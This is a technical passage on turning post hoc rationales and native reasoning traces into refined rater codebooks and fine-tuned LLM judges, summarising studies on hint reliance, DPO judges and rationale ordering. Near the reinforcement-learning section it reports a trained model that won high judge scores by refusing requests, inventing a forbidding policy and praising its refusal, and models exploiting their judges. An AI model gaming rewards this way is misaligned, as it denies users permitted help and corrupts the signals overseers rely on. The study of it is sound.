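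The wrong-rating control gives a rough estimate of how many mislabeled items pass the check. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and their rationales pass as often as rationales for deliberately false ratings. If 90% of rationales for correct labels pass and 85% of those for wrong labels do, 9.5% of the accepted labels are still wrong. If only 30% of the rationales for wrong labels passed, that share would fall to 3.6%. Real mistakes may pass more often than deliberately false ratings, because many are only one level off.

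Comparing rival explanations may catch more errors. *EVADE* (2025) looks for annotation errors in data on how two sentences relate. LLMs explain the possible labels, then score from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supports its label. In some conditions, they see the competing explanations when scoring. For ratings, a developer could generate a rationale for each of the five levels and have the verifier compare them. If the case for a 2 is much stronger than the case for the recorded 5, a person should review the story.

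### Taking the hint away

The generator is given the human's rating as a hint and the verifier is given the rationale, but a rater in use will have neither. Two studies from 2026 tested whether success with a hint continues once the hint is removed, though on problems with checkable answers.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models mathematics and programming problems with a hint that contained the answer, for example as the opinion of a Stanford professor. They called the reasoning a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. Shortcuts were hard to spot by reading the reasoning. Two leading reward models also favoured plausible shortcuts. Among the responses they accepted, the share with a correct answer exceeded the share with faithful reasoning by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in programming.

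The researchers found that when a model became certain of its answer was a better sign of whether it had taken a shortcut. They interrupted the model after each step, made it answer, and measured how certain it was. Models that took shortcuts were typically certain early on, while models that reasoned faithfully became certain gradually.

A developer can adapt this by having the verifier rate the story after each sentence of the rationale. For the lighthouse story, the probability of a 2 might rise from 0.20 to 0.25 after the rationale mentions the letter, to 0.45 after it mentions the tins and Ada, and to 0.60 at the end. A jump to 0.90 after the first sentence would suggest a leak, although some honest rationales begin with their best reason.

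The removal test is harder to apply to ratings than to mathematics. If a generator still reaches the human's rating without seeing it, it did not need the hint, so keeping only those cases would amount to forward sampling again. Also, while a wrong answer in mathematics is a failure, a model's rating of 3 for the lighthouse story may be reasonable even though it differs from the human's.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measured dependence on a hint by degrees. They trained one model to write hints for mathematics problems that another model had failed in every attempt. For a solution $\tau$ to a question $q$ with a hint $h$, the hint reliance is

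$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes this solution. A value near zero means that the model could well have written it without the hint. If $\bar\rho$ is the average over correct solutions, and $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint, then

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\bar\rho}$$

With a success rate of 50% and an average reliance of 1, the model is guaranteed to succeed at least 18% of the time without the hint. With an average reliance of 3, that minimum falls to 2.5%. In training, the researchers divided the reliance by the length of the solution, and the guarantee does not cover that version.

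Rewarding hints for low reliance raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.7% to 24.6% for one model and from 42.7% to 44.2% for another. The reward also changed the hints. For one geometry problem, the hint writer with this reward wrote an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the model given the hint solved the problem in 13% of attempts. Without the reward, the hint was 108 words long and set up most of the algebra, and the success rate was 38%.

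The kind of hint that produced the most correct answers was therefore not the kind that taught the model the most, and the same may be true of rationales. The rationale "Nothing after the letter gives us a new reason to read on" may affect the verifier less than a string of harsh complaints, but a rater can check other stories for the same problem. A developer with an open-weight generator can calculate how much each rationale relies on the rating by comparing the rationale's probability with and without the rating in the prompt. Requiring very low reliance would again remove the hard items, because the generator would hardly ever argue for those ratings without being shown them. The most direct test of removing the rationale comes after training, when the rater has to rate new stories with no rationale to read.

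### An acceptance procedure

1. Choose a verifier from a different family than the generator. Have it rate every item five times from the text and codebook alone.
2. Run the wrong-rating control on at least 100 items. If false rationales pass nearly as often as true ones, try another verifier or improve the generation prompt before going on.
3. Add each stripped rationale to the verifier's input and collect five more votes. Accept a rationale if at least three votes match the human's rating exactly and there are more matches than without it. If all five already matched without it, mark the rationale as untested.
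4. If several candidates for an item pass, keep the one with the highest gain, unless the verifier finds the rating just as often without the story. In that case, look for a leak.
5. Count the accepted rationales by rating level and by whether the verifier agreed with people unaided. Generate new candidates where few remain, and set aside the items that fail again.
6. Have someone who knows the codebook read at least 50 accepted rationales, chosen at random, along with some rejected ones and some for false ratings, without knowing which is which. The reader rates each story first, then checks every detail in the rationale against it and decides whether the reasons support the rating. A search for suspicious phrases can't replace the random sample, because it misses fluent defences of wrong labels. Even if all 50 accepted rationales are sound, up to about 6% of the rest could still be faulty,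 so a large dataset needs a larger sample.

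## Using the rationales to train a rater or rewrite its codebook

A developer can use the accepted rationales to rewrite the codebook or to fine-tune a rater. Rewriting the codebook requires only the criteria that recur across many rationales, so a few poor rationales do little harm. A fine-tuned rater has to write its own rationale before it has a rating, so fine-tuning is harder.

Zhang and colleagues tested post hoc rationales only for refining codebooks. Their fine-tuning experiments used traces from models that had not seen the human's rating. The evidence on training with explanations of a known label comes from other studies, mostly of judges that pick the better of two responses.

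### From traces to a new codebook

Zhang and colleagues revise the instructions and the rubric separately:

1. They sample 10 traces for each rating level. An LLM turns the reasoning patterns that these traces share into step-by-step instructions and leaves the rubric alone.
2. They sample 50 traces for each level, and an LLM lists the critiques in each one, such as "The lack of a coherent plot".
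3. An embedding model converts each critique to a vector, so that critiques with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers group the vectors into clusters and keep the critiques nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. An LLM receives these critiques with their rating levels, along with the old codebook, and rewrites only the rubric.

Step 3 removes atypical remarks. Even a trace that ends in a 5 may mention a flaw. Without this step, the new rubric could list that flaw as a sign of an excellent story.

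In the refined complexity rubric, a story rated 2 has few elements, and they are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Under the new instructions, the rater looks for characters, events, plot, themes or setting, then judges whether they are developed and connected, so a confused plot no longer counts as complex. Claude and the DeepSeek model had given the same story a 1 and a 3, respectively. With the new codebook, both gave it a 2, matching the human rating.

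The full version of this codebook also has a mistake near the end, where a rubric about complexity includes the instruction "Rate solely based on the Engagement criterion". Someone who knows the task should read a refined codebook before any model uses it.

### How much the new codebooks helped

Zhang and colleagues gave the refined codebooks to the same four models as before. These are the averages over eight tasks:

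| Measure | Original codebook | Refined with DeepSeek-R1 traces | Refined with gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with people | 0.316 | 0.361 | 0.341 |
| ICC3 with people | 0.388 | 0.429 | 0.419 |
| Mean squared error | 2.025 | 1.645 | 1.777 |
| ICC3 among the four models | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.607 |

Ignoring ties, the rise in tau from 0.316 to 0.361 means that a model orders about 68 of every 100 pairs as people do, up from 66. The typical error falls from 1.4 levels to 1.3. These gains are modest but require no training.

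With DeepSeek-R1 traces, tau rose on all eight tasks, though the rise was statistically significant on only three. The largest rise was on story complexity, from 0.428 to 0.512. With gpt-oss-120b traces, tau on that task fell to 0.401, so trying more than one generator is worthwhile.

After the codebook was refined with DeepSeek-R1 traces, the four models agreed less with one another on story engagement (0.810, down from 0.883) but more with people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had given the models a shared bias. If so, a developer who chose codebooks by agreement among models would have kept the old codebook, even though it was worse.

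To see which half of the codebook mattered, the researchers also refined each half alone. The table shows tau for three tasks.

| Task | Original | New instructions | New rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story engagement | 0.303 | 0.372 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.359 | 0.370 |
| Summary consistency | 0.166 | 0.168 | 0.185 | 0.188 |

On each task, one half of the rewritten codebook alone gives nearly all of the full rewrite's gain, or exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what each original codebook lacked. The summary codebook had no detailed rating scale, so a new rubric helped, while the chatbot codebook already had a detailed rubric but needed a procedure.

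The method needs few traces. On story engagement, using 5 traces per level for the instructions and 20 per level for the rubric raised tau from 0.303 to 0.370. The standard setting of 10 and 50 gave 0.380, 20 and 60 gave 0.396, and 30 and 70 gave only 0.363. These results come from a single task, so the differences between settings may be noise. On a five-point scale, the smallest setting uses at most 125 traces, few enough for one person to read all of them.

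### Using post hoc rationales in the pipeline

The same steps work with post hoc rationales, which raised tau on all three tasks where Zhang and colleagues tried them. However, the instructions and the rubric draw on different information in the text. An LLM can turn the order of work in a native trace into instructions, but a post hoc rationale follows the layout that the developer's prompt asked for, so instructions based on it may only repeat that prompt. On story engagement, where new instructions raised tau most, post hoc rationales did clearly worse than native traces. But a new rubric helped about as much on that task, and post hoc rationales did no worse on tau for chatbot correctness, where the instructions mattered more than the rubric, so it is unclear how much this problem matters in practice.

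Stock complaints are a bigger risk for the rubric. If the generator calls the prose flat whenever it has to explain a low rating, those complaints form a large, tight cluster, and step 3 selects one of them. The rationales for false ratings from the wrong-rating control can expose this. Suppose the developer counts critiques in rationales for a 2, with these invented results:

| Critique | Stories that people rated 2 | Stories falsely labelled 2 |
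|---|---|---|
| The prose is flat | 40% | 38% |
| One good idea, left undeveloped | 35% | 10% |

The generator would write the first critique about any story rated 2, while the second depends on the story and belongs in the rubric. The lighthouse story could contribute to a line such as "One detail raises a question, but most of the story does nothing with it." The developer can then rate held-out stories with the old and new codebooks and keep the one whose ratings agree better with people's.

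Zhang and colleagues see the refined codebook as a starting point for automated prompt optimisation, in which an LLM keeps rewriting a prompt to improve its results. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such a loop. A judge labels each explanation and gives a reason, and another LLM rewrites the rubric based on the judge's errors. If the judge and a person both fail an explanation, a third model compares their reasons, so a correct label given for the wrong reason also counts as an error.

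That comparison needs human-written reasons. Post hoc rationales would be a poor replacement because the loop would then push the judge towards generated reasons that may differ from the annotator's own.

### Fine-tuning on native traces

For fine-tuning, the rater's input is the codebook and the text, and its target output is the reasoning followed by the rating. Zhang and colleagues use the standard loss, which falls as the target becomes more probable. It splits into two parts:

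$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(t', y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(t' \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, t')\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the rater with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the input, $t'$ is the trace and $y$ is the human's rating. The first part trains the rater to write the trace, and the second trains it to give the human's rating after the trace.

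A 100-word rationale has roughly 130 tokens and the rating has one, so the rating is less than 1% of the text the rater learns to predict. A rater can therefore reduce its loss by learning the style of the rationales without rating any better. Zhang and colleagues used tau on a validation set to decide when to stop training, which guards against this.

They trained two open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. The results below are tau values for the Qwen3-based model, with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

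| Task | Before training | Traces and ratings | Ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.463 | 0.329 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
| Summary consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.193 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| Translation | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.162 | 0.297 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
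| Average | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.191 |

Traces from gpt-oss-120b gave almost the same average, 0.280. The Llama-based model improved from 0.151 to 0.216, but it got slightly worse on both story tasks.

On story engagement, the Qwen3-based rater's ranking of stories fell to hardly better than chance. Its mean squared error improved from 1.939 to 1.364, so a developer who looked only at the error would have missed the decline. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of good data for this criterion. But tau more than doubled for complexity, which the same workers rated on the same stories, so a shortage of stories alone can't explain the decline.

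The gap between 0.281 and 0.191 probably overstates what the traces contributed beyond ratings alone. Zhang and colleagues trained the trace models on one task at a time, but they describe the ratings-only model as trained on data "across all tasks". If that was a single model for all eight tasks, mixing criteria and scales may have hurt its performance. It also started as a reasoning model and had to answer without reasoning, which may also have hurt it.

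The fine-tuned rater's score of 0.281 also remained below the 0.316 that the four larger models averaged when prompted with the original codebooks. A small fine-tuned rater makes most sense when the texts have to stay on the developer's own machines or when the volume is too large for a proprietary model.

### Judges trained on explanations of a known verdict

Two studies from 2024 trained judges on text from a model that had been given the verdict. Both used small models that did not write long reasoning traces by default.

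In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to choose the better of two responses. In one variant, which they call post-rationalization, the prompt named the winner and asked for an explanation ("Explain why response A is better than response B", or the reverse). They then trained the judge to write this explanation and the verdict from a prompt that didn't name the winner, using the same kind of loss as Zhang and colleagues.

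They compared it with two methods that used the judge's unaided reasoning. One trained the judge to imitate only the judgments that reached the right verdict. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the judge to favour a correct judgment over an incorrect one. Each judge trained on either UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, or UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The table shows accuracy after three rounds, on held-out data of the same kind and on RewardBench, which none of the judges had trained on.

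| Training text | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | UltraInteract | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct judgments | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Own correct and incorrect judgments (DPO) | 73.6% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Explanations of the known winner | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

Training on the explanations worked as well as DPO on familiar data but failed on other data. On RewardBench, it made the judge less accurate than the untrained version, which scored 75% to 78%. Accuracy there also fell further with each round. For the judge trained on UltraInteract, it dropped from 68.6% to 61.4% to 58.2%, while accuracy on UltraInteract kept rising. A developer who tested only on held-out items from the training dataset would have missed the decline.

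Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations differed too much from what the judge would write itself. It could reproduce them on familiar items, but on new ones it wrote different text that its training had not prepared it for. Another of their experiments supports this. A judge trained on GPT-4's judgments, which were written without knowledge of the winner, also scored poorly at first (69.6% on RewardBench), so unfamiliar text can cause harm even when its author did not know the answer. Two further rounds of training on the judge's own correct judgments raised the score to 78.3%.

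The comparison is weaker because the researchers trained the judge on explanations with a learning rate twenty times higher than for the other methods. A higher learning rate changes the weights more, which can also make a model forget what it knew.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used hints in a different way. For every pair of answers, they told Qwen2, with 7 billion parameters, that the better answer was the better one and asked for a rationale. They then told it the opposite and asked again. This gave them one judgment for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict, which they added to pairs from eight unaided attempts. Their judge, Con-J, trained on these pairs with DPO:

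$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left[\eta \log \frac{\pi(j^+ \mid p)}{\pi_0(j^+ \mid p)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(j^- \mid p)}{\pi_0(j^- \mid p)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $j^+$ is the judgment with the right verdict, and $j^-$ is the one with the wrong verdict. $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as $j^+$ becomes more probable relative to $j^-$.

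| Version of Con-J | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Without hinted judgments | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Imitation of right judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |

Hinted judgments raised accuracy on text creation by 11 points. Part of that gain may come from having more data, because without hints a pair of answers provides no contrasting judgments if all eight attempts reach the same verdict. Training by imitation alone barely improved on the untrained model. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can both be correct judgments. A model that imitates them may learn the shared wording without learning when each judgment is correct.

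The wrong-rating control already produces similar pairs for ratings, such as one rationale for the human's rating of 2 and another for a false rating of 4. A developer could use these pairs for DPO. The false rating should again be two levels away from the human's, because otherwise the rater would learn to avoid reasonable arguments for a neighbouring rating.

Con-J's verdicts improved faster than its explanations. As training went on, GPT-4o graded Con-J's rationales as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. One example question asked how much of a 2,000-metre line remained after soldiers had built 350 metres a day for three days, and one of the two answers got the distance wrong. Con-J chose the other answer, but in its rationale it described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate".

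Later work relies less on hinted text alone. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek used hinted critiques only to prepare their judge for reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own critiques and earns a reward when its scores match the label. They saw the shortcuts in hinted critiques as a reason for this second stage. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts from human-written critiques. A separate model uses the criteria in them to reward good steps in the judge's critiques on data that has only outcomes. This method improved judges across seven benchmarks but needs human critiques for part of the data.

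### The loss of doubt

A rationale written for a known rating supports that rating from its first sentence. The lighthouse rationale could dismiss the pantry scene at once because it was written after the story had received a 2. A rater trained on such rationales has to favour a rating within a sentence or two, before it has weighed any evidence. If it favours the wrong one, none of its training examples shows how to change course, whereas the native trace includes a revision from a 3 to a 2.

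In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on mathematics. They gave 100 problems to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct answers | Tokens per response | Words of doubt |
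|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the thinking behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution with the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 unaided responses or 800 responses written with the full solution in view. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. All the training responses were correct, so a filter on the final answer would have accepted both sets.

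The second set was also much shorter, which could explain part of the fall. But in another experiment, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words directly during reinforcement learning, and performance also dropped, though by less.

The second row of the table suggests that rationales written from a rating might still express doubt. A model that saw a solution without the thinking behind it expressed almost as much doubt as one that saw nothing, and a rating alone contains even less information about how to reason. However, those models had to solve a problem, whereas a post hoc prompt asks for a short defence of a given rating, which probably removes doubt whatever the hint contains. Adding "wait" to finished rationales would not make the model reconsider the rating. Asking why the given rating fits better than the adjacent ones would at least keep the comparison between ratings.

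The harm also depends on how varied the task is. In chemistry, with six question types, training with the solution in view shortened the reasoning and improved accuracy. In mathematics, it worked well on up to 128 training problems but fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning at 512, and it hurt performance on new kinds of problems at every training set size. Mahan and colleagues' judge similarly did well on familiar data but poorly on RewardBench. The harm may therefore be small for a rater that scores one criterion on one kind of story, but it could be large for a general-purpose rater.

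### Putting the rating first

A developer can avoid part of this problem by training the rater to give the rating before the rationale. In use, the rater can stop after the rating. The rationale then cannot influence the rating, but it may still help the model learn during training.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model saw multiple-choice questions with their answers and wrote a rationale for each. Three much smaller models then trained on these rationales, placed before or after the answer. The researchers also tried rationales with the words in scrambled order. These are averages over the three models and three sets of commonsense questions:

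| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 72.0% |

Post hoc rationales helped whether they came before or after the answer, but they helped more after it. In that position, they kept most of their benefit even when their text was scrambled, and a few important words from each rationale worked about as well as the whole. Models trained this way seem to learn which features of a question go with which answer, not how to follow an argument. For the lighthouse story, words such as "letter", "tins" and "undeveloped" might provide most of the benefit.

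The result may not carry over to stripped rationales and current raters. The example rationale in Wadhwa and colleagues' paper begins "The answer is B because", so a model trained to write such a rationale first still had to give an answer before any reasons. The largest of the three student models had about 2 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Still, the comparison takes only one more training run on the same data, with the order of rationale and label switched, and a rater that outputs a single digit needs far less compute to run.

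### Reinforcement learning on the ratings alone

An open-weight rater can also learn from human ratings without rationales. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning, gives a rating and receives a reward that depends on how close the rating is to the human's. Nobody else has to supply the reasoning, so it stays close to what the rater would write anyway.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, tested how much native traces add to this. Their labels came from gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Qwen3 judges either learned from its full reasoning traces and then went through reinforcement learning, or went through reinforcement learning alone. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was as follows:

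| Judge | Reinforcement learning alone | Traces, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| 8 billion parameters | 85.99 | 89.34 |

The traces added less than one point for the smaller judge and about three for the larger one. A 14-billion-parameter judge that trained on scores alone and gave no reasoning reached 87.82. Zhang and colleagues got poor results from training on ratings alone, but this judge had far more labels, all from one consistent model. Noisy human ratings would be harder to learn from.

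Judges with 8 billion parameters scored higher after training on longer traces. Their scores were 79.88 with traces averaging 43 tokens, 85.99 with 200 tokens and 89.34 with 982. A post hoc rationale of 100 words is near the short end of this range. Lengthening it may not help, because a generator that has already been given the rating may fill the extra space with stock complaints.

The study also found that rubrics from gpt-oss-120b raised the score of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.73 to 60.90, but that of a fine-tuned one only from 87.82 to 89.72. A better codebook therefore matters most when the developer can't train the rater.

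The gap between the judges with and without traces widened when they supplied rewards for training other models. Models trained against the judges without traces soon learned to exploit them, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained against the judges with traces scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but one got its high scores by refusing requests, inventing a policy that forbade them and praising its own refusal. Even if a rater agrees well with people on a fixed test set, a developer who plans to train other models with it needs to read the outputs it rewards.

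For ratings from 1 to 5, the reward in this study would be $1 - (\hat{s} - s)^2/16$, where $\hat{s}$ is the rater's score and $s$ is the human's. A score that is off by one level still gets a reward of 0.94, so an unsure rater does best by giving scores near the middle of the scale. Those scores keep the error low but rank the stories badly, so the developer should track tau throughout training.

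If a developer has only labels and an open-weight rater, reinforcement learning on the ratings is a sensible first attempt. If the rater rarely reaches some ratings on its own, the developer can first train it briefly on accepted rationales, as DeepSeek did with hinted critiques. The developer should test the rater after each stage on held-out stories and on texts from another source, because the damage to Mahan and colleagues' judge appeared only on the second kind of test.

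## Quality and cost compared with native traces

The only direct comparison of post hoc rationales with native traces on rating tasks seems to be a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They refined three codebooks in two ways, with native traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with post hoc rationales, and gave each version to the same four models. These are the averages over the four models:

| Task | Measure | Original codebook | Native traces | Post hoc rationales | Share of the native gain |
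|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story engagement | Tau | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.330 | 35% |
| | ICC3 | 0.514 | 0.559 | 0.533 | 42% |
| | Squared error | 2.044 | 1.525 | 1.743 | 58% |
| Chatbot correctness | Tau | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.376 | 138% |
| | ICC3 | 0.451 | 0.485 | 0.484 | 97% |
| | Squared error | 1.920 | 1.724 | 2.275 | None (worse) |
| Summary consistency | Tau | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 27% |
| | ICC3 | 0.150 | 0.178 | 0.160 | 36% |
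| | Squared error | 2.861 | 2.591 | 2.533 | 121% |

The last column gives the improvement from post hoc rationales as a percentage of the improvement from native traces. For tau on story engagement, that is 0.027/0.077, or 35%. These percentages are unstable where the native gain is small. On chatbot correctness, native traces raised tau by only 0.016, so the post hoc gain, which was 0.006 larger, comes out at 138%.

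Averaged over the three tasks, tau was 0.274 with the original codebooks, 0.293 with post hoc rationales and 0.313 with native traces. Post hoc rationales achieved about half of the gain from native traces. Ignoring ties, a model using the post hoc codebook disagrees with people on the order of about one more pair of texts in 100 than a model using the native codebook.

### How far to trust the comparison

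Zhang and colleagues call the post hoc method highly effective, but "promising" would be fairer. In their discussion, they cite gains on both tasks, although the experiment had three, and omit the chatbot result, where tau and squared error moved in opposite directions.

The differences can be judged against how much tau changes when another model generates the native traces. With traces from gpt-oss-120b, tau was 0.391 on story engagement, 0.378 on chatbot correctness and 0.177 on summary consistency, each within about 0.01 of the value for DeepSeek-R1. The post hoc result for chatbot correctness is just as close, so there is no reason to think post hoc rationales did better there. On summary consistency, their tau was 0.016 lower, a gap only slightly larger than the one between the two native generators.

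The gap of 0.050 on story engagement is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues tried different numbers of native traces on this task, and even the least successful gave a tau of 0.363, well above the 0.330 for post hoc rationales. Engagement is also the most subjective of the three criteria, so it is the kind of task where a developer would most want a good substitute for native traces.

The table with the post hoc results has no significance marks, unlike the paper's main tables. For codebooks, the significance test compares the four models' scores before and after refinement. With four models, the average gain must exceed about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual gains to be significant. A small gain shared by all four models can therefore be significant when a larger but uneven one is not. On chatbot correctness, for example, the rise to 0.370 with DeepSeek-R1 traces was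 significant, but a rise to 0.379 with GPT-4o traces was not. We therefore can't tell from the size of the post hoc gains whether they are significant. The test also provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for a new sample of texts, because it treats the models as the sample.

A bigger problem is that the post hoc generator is unnamed. If it was a proprietary model, the comparison varies both the method and the model, so the lower tau could be due to a weaker model. If it was DeepSeek-R1, the comparison varies only the method, but it does not test post hoc rationales in their intended use, with a strong model whose traces are hidden. Either way, the comparison does not show how rationales from a late-2026 model would perform.

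### Why the error can rise while the order improves

With the post hoc codebook for chatbot correctness, squared error rose from 1.920 to 2.275, which is worse than with no refinement, but tau was slightly higher than with native traces and ICC3 was almost identical. Unlike squared error, tau and ICC3 ignore a constant offset, so the new codebook probably shifted the ratings up or down as a whole.

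The size of such a shift is easy to estimate. Mean squared error is the square of the average offset plus the variance of the individual errors:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average offset})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

If the original ratings had no offset and the variance stayed the same, a shift of 0.6 levels would account for the whole rise of 0.355. A single model could also have caused the rise if its error was about 3.34 and the other three models' error stayed at 1.92.

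LLM raters already tend to be strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive LLM judges on seven sets of texts with graded human ratings. On six of the sets, every judge gave lower average ratings than people did. A rubric full of complaints from post hoc rationales could make LLM raters even stricter, though Zhang and colleagues do not report whether their chatbot ratings were too high or too low.

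A developer can measure each model's offset by averaging the signed difference between its ratings and the human ones on a few hundred held-out items. If every model rates too low by a similar amount, adding the same constant to all their ratings fixes most of the error. If the offset differs between models, each needs its own correction. A school that assigns grades from the ratings has to correct the offset before using the codebook, while a company that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can ignore a constant offset.

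### Visible reasoning as a third option

A developer can also use a model with no hidden thinking. The model writes its reasoning in the answer before it gives a rating, so forward sampling works exactly as it does with native traces and needs no stripping or label-recovery check.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that does not produce a reasoning trace before it answers. They do not give separate sampling details for this experiment, but they describe it as a test of the same framework. The table compares the resulting codebooks with those from post hoc rationales.

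| Task | Tau, post hoc | Tau, GPT-4o | Squared error, original | Squared error, post hoc | Squared error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story engagement | 0.330 | 0.359 | 2.044 | 1.743 | 1.956 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.376 | 0.379 | 1.920 | 2.275 | 1.798 |
| Summary consistency | 0.172 | 0.169 | 2.861 | 2.533 | 2.904 |

GPT-4o's reasoning gave a better order than post hoc rationales on stories and roughly the same order on the other two tasks. Post hoc rationales had lower squared error on stories and summaries but much higher squared error on chatbot responses. Each method also had a higher squared error than the original codebook on one task. Averaged over the three tasks, tau was 0.293 for post hoc rationales, 0.302 for GPT-4o's reasoning and 0.313 for DeepSeek-R1 traces.

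The GPT-4o results cover all eight tasks. Average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.339, almost the same as with native traces from gpt-oss-120b (0.341) but lower than with those from DeepSeek-R1 (0.361). The average error fell from 2.025 to 1.889, compared with 1.777 for gpt-oss-120b's traces and 1.645 for DeepSeek-R1's. On story complexity, GPT-4o's reasoning made the codebook worse, with tau falling from 0.428 to 0.387.

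*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges with and without explicit reasoning and finds that reasoning helps most in domains that demand a lot of it, and helps less as models get larger. When both kinds of judge reach the same verdict, the one without reasoning is preferable because it uses fewer tokens. Rating a story for engagement requires little step-by-step deduction, so a long native trace may add less there than on a mathematics problem. This could explain why an old model without hidden thinking comes this close.

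Fine-tuning showed a clearer difference. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-based rater on reasoning from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Average tau rose from 0.197 before training to 0.237 with GPT-4o and 0.281 with DeepSeek-R1. Squared error fell from 2.193 to 1.833 with GPT-4o and 1.752 with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's reasoning therefore produced about half the gain in tau and about four fifths of the reduction in squared error that DeepSeek-R1's traces did.

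| Task | Tau before training | GPT-4o reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.326 | 0.463 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.118 | 0.048 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.341 | 0.319 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.264 |

Story engagement got worse with either kind of text, so the failure is not specific to native traces. The largest losses from using GPT-4o were on story complexity and chatbot correctness. GPT-4o is weaker than DeepSeek-R1 and also has no hidden thinking, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

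There is no matching figure for post hoc rationales, and Mahan and colleagues' judge did badly on unfamiliar data after training on explanations of a known verdict. For fine-tuning, the evidence therefore favors visible forward reasoning as the substitute for hidden traces.

Developers can still buy access to models suitable for this. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's V4 models can run with thinking turned off. A weaker version of the same idea is to ask a current proprietary reasoning model for a short explanation before its rating. The model may have already reached the rating in its hidden thinking, which would make the explanation post hoc even though the model was not given the human's label.

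### Counting the calls

Zhang and colleagues' only claim about cost is that post hoc rationales are more expensive because they take several rounds of LLM calls. Whether that is true depends on how many candidates developers generate, which models they use, and how often the generator would have matched the human rating unaided.

Zhang and colleagues' forward sampling makes 16 calls for every item. A developer who draws one attempt at a time can stop at the first match and store the same trace. If each attempt matches with probability $p$, the average number of calls per item is

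$$\sum_{j=0}^{15}(1-p)^j = \frac{1-(1-p)^{16}}{p}$$

because attempt $j+1$ takes place only if the first $j$ attempts all failed. Dividing this by the share of items that get a trace, $1-(1-p)^{16}$, leaves $1/p$ calls per usable trace.

| Chance of a match $p$ | Calls per item if the developer stops at a match | Calls per usable trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
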